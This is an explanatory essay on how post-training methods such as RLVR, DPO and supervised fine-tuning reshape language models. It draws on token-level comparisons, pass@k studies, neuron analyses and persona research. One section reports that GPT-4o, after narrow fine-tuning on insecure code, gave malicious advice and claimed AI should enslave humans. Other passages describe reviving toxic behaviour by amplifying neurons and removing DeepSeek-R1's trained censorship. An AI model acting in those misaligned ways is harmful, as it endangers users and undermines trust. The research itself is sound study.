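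The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic or safety-related words, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Words that carried facts seldom changed. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also describes this decline for instruction-tuned models. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B and found more disagreement where the base model was uncertain.

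An exact tilt would produce a pattern like this. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all answers with the same opening, c, gives the probability of the next token, t:

p(t after c) = a(t after c) · V(c, t) / V(c)

Here V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. A token's probability therefore changes only where the choice of token affects the eventual reward. If one opening leads to a correct solution 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, conditioning on correctness multiplies the odds of the first opening over the second by four. If choosing "so" or "therefore" makes no difference to correctness, the odds between them stay the same.

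However, changing a few tokens' probabilities can greatly change the probability of the whole answer. If training raises five tokens in a 100-token answer from 10% to 90% each and leaves the other 95 unchanged, the answer becomes 9⁵ = 59,049 times as likely. The comparison also has the base model continue from the tuned model's words, so once an answer has begun with "I'm sorry, but", the base model will probably refuse too. The pattern isn't specific to preference training either, because two of the three tuned models that Lin and colleagues compared with their base models had only supervised fine-tuning.

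### Which tokens matter for reasoning

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared whole next-token distributions before and after RLVR, using problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The comparison covered Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained from it. One was trained with SimpleRL, a conservative GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability.

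The base and trained models' next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO. Where they clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three (over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and 80% for DAPO). At those positions, only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

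Meng and colleagues then swapped tokens between the models. In one test, the base model generated the answer, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed by more than a threshold. In the reverse test, the trained model generated the answer and the base model supplied the token wherever the distributions differed by that much.

| Trained version | Main writer | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
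|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 26% | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | Below 8.5% |

With enough swaps, the mixture must behave much like the trained model, because the trained model's choice is used wherever the two models disagree. The informative result is how few swaps this takes. But the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have found the solutions alone. Similarly, a tutor who supplied 280 well-chosen words could lead a student through a proof the student would not have found alone.

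*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recovered the trained model's accuracy with fewer replacements by selecting tokens according to the signed change in their log probability, which shows whether training made a token more or less likely. It attributes the sparsity to the training gradient, which concentrates on low-probability tokens. Rewarding a sampled token with probability p raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, so the logit of a token already at 99% hardly changes.

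### Inside a model trained to avoid toxic text

A behaviour can disappear from a model's answers while the parts of the model that produced it remain. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for those parts in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 355 million parameters. Each layer has thousands of neurons. A neuron responds to certain patterns in the context by adding a list of numbers to the model's running state, which makes some tokens more likely. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose lists made insults and obscenities more likely.

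They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The weights, including those of the toxic neurons, hardly changed. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the running state so that it activated those neurons less.

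To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the pattern-detecting weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no rise in perplexity, so the neurons still worked after DPO. The test is weaker evidence that the change reversed what DPO had done, since the same change might raise toxicity in a model that never went through DPO. In the published version, Lee and colleagues report that DPO also bypassed toxic capabilities in Llama 2 7B without removing them.

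Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They took four models before DPO and set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its level after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

DPO instead slightly changed the activity of neurons throughout the network. Just over half of the changes reduced toxicity and the rest increased it, leaving a net reduction. Some of the helpful changes weakened neurons that promote toxic text, and others strengthened neurons that oppose it. When Yang and colleagues copied only helpful changes into the original models, toxicity fell about as much as it had with DPO, and more in two of the four models. This is partly because they left out the changes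 that increased toxicity.

Both studies found that DPO barely changed the weights. We would also expect the capability to survive a tilt, which lowers the probability of toxic answers without making it zero. But so many neurons contribute to the change that removing any small component would not recover the base model.

### One attempt and many attempts

If RLVR only reweights solutions, the base model should find them too, given more attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability s on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k.

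Yue and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For code and images, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

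A made-up example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of success rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model almost never solves the harder problem.

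The base model's successes might have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME 2024. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. The trained model's solutions also had low perplexity under the base model, although this check covered only two problems.

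Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. Their results support reweighting in a loose sense but are evidence against an exact tilt. With rewards of 0 and 1, an exact tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem. At β = 0.2, a success rate of 0.1% would rise to about 13%. No problem would become harder, so pass@k should not fall at any k.

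In one controlled run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell. The controlled runs had no KL penalty, so their objective had no tilted target, but adding a small penalty lowered success within 128 attempts even further. The loss of variety explains part of the decline, since raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

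Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. The training text came from another model, so the distilled model wasn't limited to learning from its base model's samples.

### Can longer or better-ordered training go further?

Liu, Diao and colleagues challenged the idea of a fixed limit in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that the trained model solved some problems on which the starting model failed at every attempt. This is good evidence that the shorter runs hadn't reached the limit of reinforcement learning. It doesn't prove that the solutions were absent from the starting model, because a model with a success rate of about 1% can still fail 256 times in a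 row. *ProRL* also resets the reference model during training, which lets successive tilts accumulate into a much larger one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on tasks in a planned order, called a curriculum, can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. A simple calculation suggests why order could matter. Suppose a hard problem needs three steps and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to reward. If training on easier problems first raised the success rate on each step to 90%, the model would solve the hard problem 73% of the time.

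People can call this outcome reweighting, because the base model could already perform every step, or new behaviour, because it would almost never have combined them. The probabilities are the same under either description, so the choice depends on whether a one-in-a-million combination counts as something the base model could do.

### How far each kind of training moves the model

In Dymetman's five-answer example, the conditioned base model is the policy closest to the base model among those that give only valid answers, with a KL divergence of 0.69. A teacher might instead always give answer 1, which is valid but has a probability of only 10% in the base model. A student that copies this teacher perfectly also gives only valid answers, but its KL divergence from the base model is log 10 ≈ 2.30.

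In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that this difference appears in practice. When reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier ability each model lost. They argue that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours solutions close to the base model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can lead arbitrarily far from it.

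Meng and colleagues found a similar contrast on Qwen2.5-32B. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more token distributions than DAPO did, and its changes extended throughout the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking test to mathematics and reasoning problems and also concluded that GRPO changes the base model's distribution much less than supervised fine-tuning does.

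The source of the training text could explain much of this contrast. Supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers would also have as its target the base model conditioned on answering correctly, so the supervised loss doesn't by itself force the model to move far. A comparison therefore changes both the training method and the source of the text if it uses a teacher's solutions for supervised fine-tuning and the model's own solutions for reinforcement learning.

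### Narrow training and broad conduct

A small KL divergence on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as before on other prompts. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, for example, preference training on cybercrime also made answers about violence safer.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The study used supervised fine-tuning, so it shows that the effects of narrow training can spread to unrelated tasks, but not how often this happens with preference training.

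As with the loss of steerability, the tilted distribution can't predict such effects, because it treats each prompt separately. One explanation is that a base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and that fine-tuning selects among them. If P(c) is the weight on a character c, the model's probability for an answer is

a(y) = Σ P(c) · a(y given c)

Suppose a malicious programmer character starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000 and is three times as likely as the other characters to write each insecure program. After ten such programs, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and raises the weight to 86%. The new weights apply to every prompt, so answers about politics or marriage change along with the code. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is similar, with "text from a helpful assistant" as the condition.

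### Evidence for selecting a character

The best support comes from a control experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, so the code no longer suggested a malicious author. Broad misalignment didn't appear.

Lin and colleagues showed that a base model can already act as an assistant when given a suitable prompt. Their method, URIAL, adds general instructions and three sample exchanges before each request, without changing the weights. On 1,000 varied requests, strong base models with this prompt matched or surpassed Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning, and Llama 2 70B Chat, which also had RLHF. The sample answers consistently acknowledged the question first and ended with a summary and safety advice, so the base models did well partly by reproducing a style that evaluators like.

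Models' internal activity also provides evidence. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared this activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found several patterns that they interpreted as misaligned characters. The one they called a toxic persona most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good conduct.

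The account leaves much unexplained. The model trained on insecure code answered most questions normally, so training can't simply have replaced one character with another. A mixture of characters could explain this, but some mixture fits almost any pattern of behaviour, so the account makes a prediction only if researchers identify the characters and their weights before training. It also doesn't explain why training would favour a broadly malicious character over the narrower habit of writing insecure code. Finally, selecting the character of an excellent mathematician helps only if the base model can already do the mathematics, so the account explains little about abilities that a model builds up over a long curriculum.

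### Fine-tuning as a change to the whole model

Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the model itself rather than adding a thin layer over a neutral core. Instruction tuning and RLHF update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they produce a different policy. Lin adds that the core was never neutral, because the pretraining text already had its own norms and omissions.

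His main example is DeepSeek-R1. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Those filters can be removed, but the downloadable weights also contain some of the censorship. When a prompt mixes an ordinary task with a sensitive question, the model may stop reasoning step by step, which suggests that the political training affects more than whether the model refuses.

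Independent groups have nevertheless removed much of this censorship. Some fine-tuned the model on factual answers to the questions it had refused, and others edited or removed the weights most closely associated with censorship. They reported that the altered models kept most of their reasoning ability. Zhicheng Lin concludes that the censorship is a substantial but partly editable component of the model.

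Much of this is compatible with reweighting, because Lin's claim concerns weights and the tilted distribution concerns probabilities. A network can change thousands of neurons slightly and still give its old answers in new proportions, as the toxicity experiments suggest. The views conflict over what happens when someone reverses the training. If fine-tuning only selected a character, a prompt or a little further training should bring back the base model's other behaviour. Dierking and colleagues' models did regain their steerability quickly, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, further training on ordinary text didn't restore the base model's ability to predict such text.
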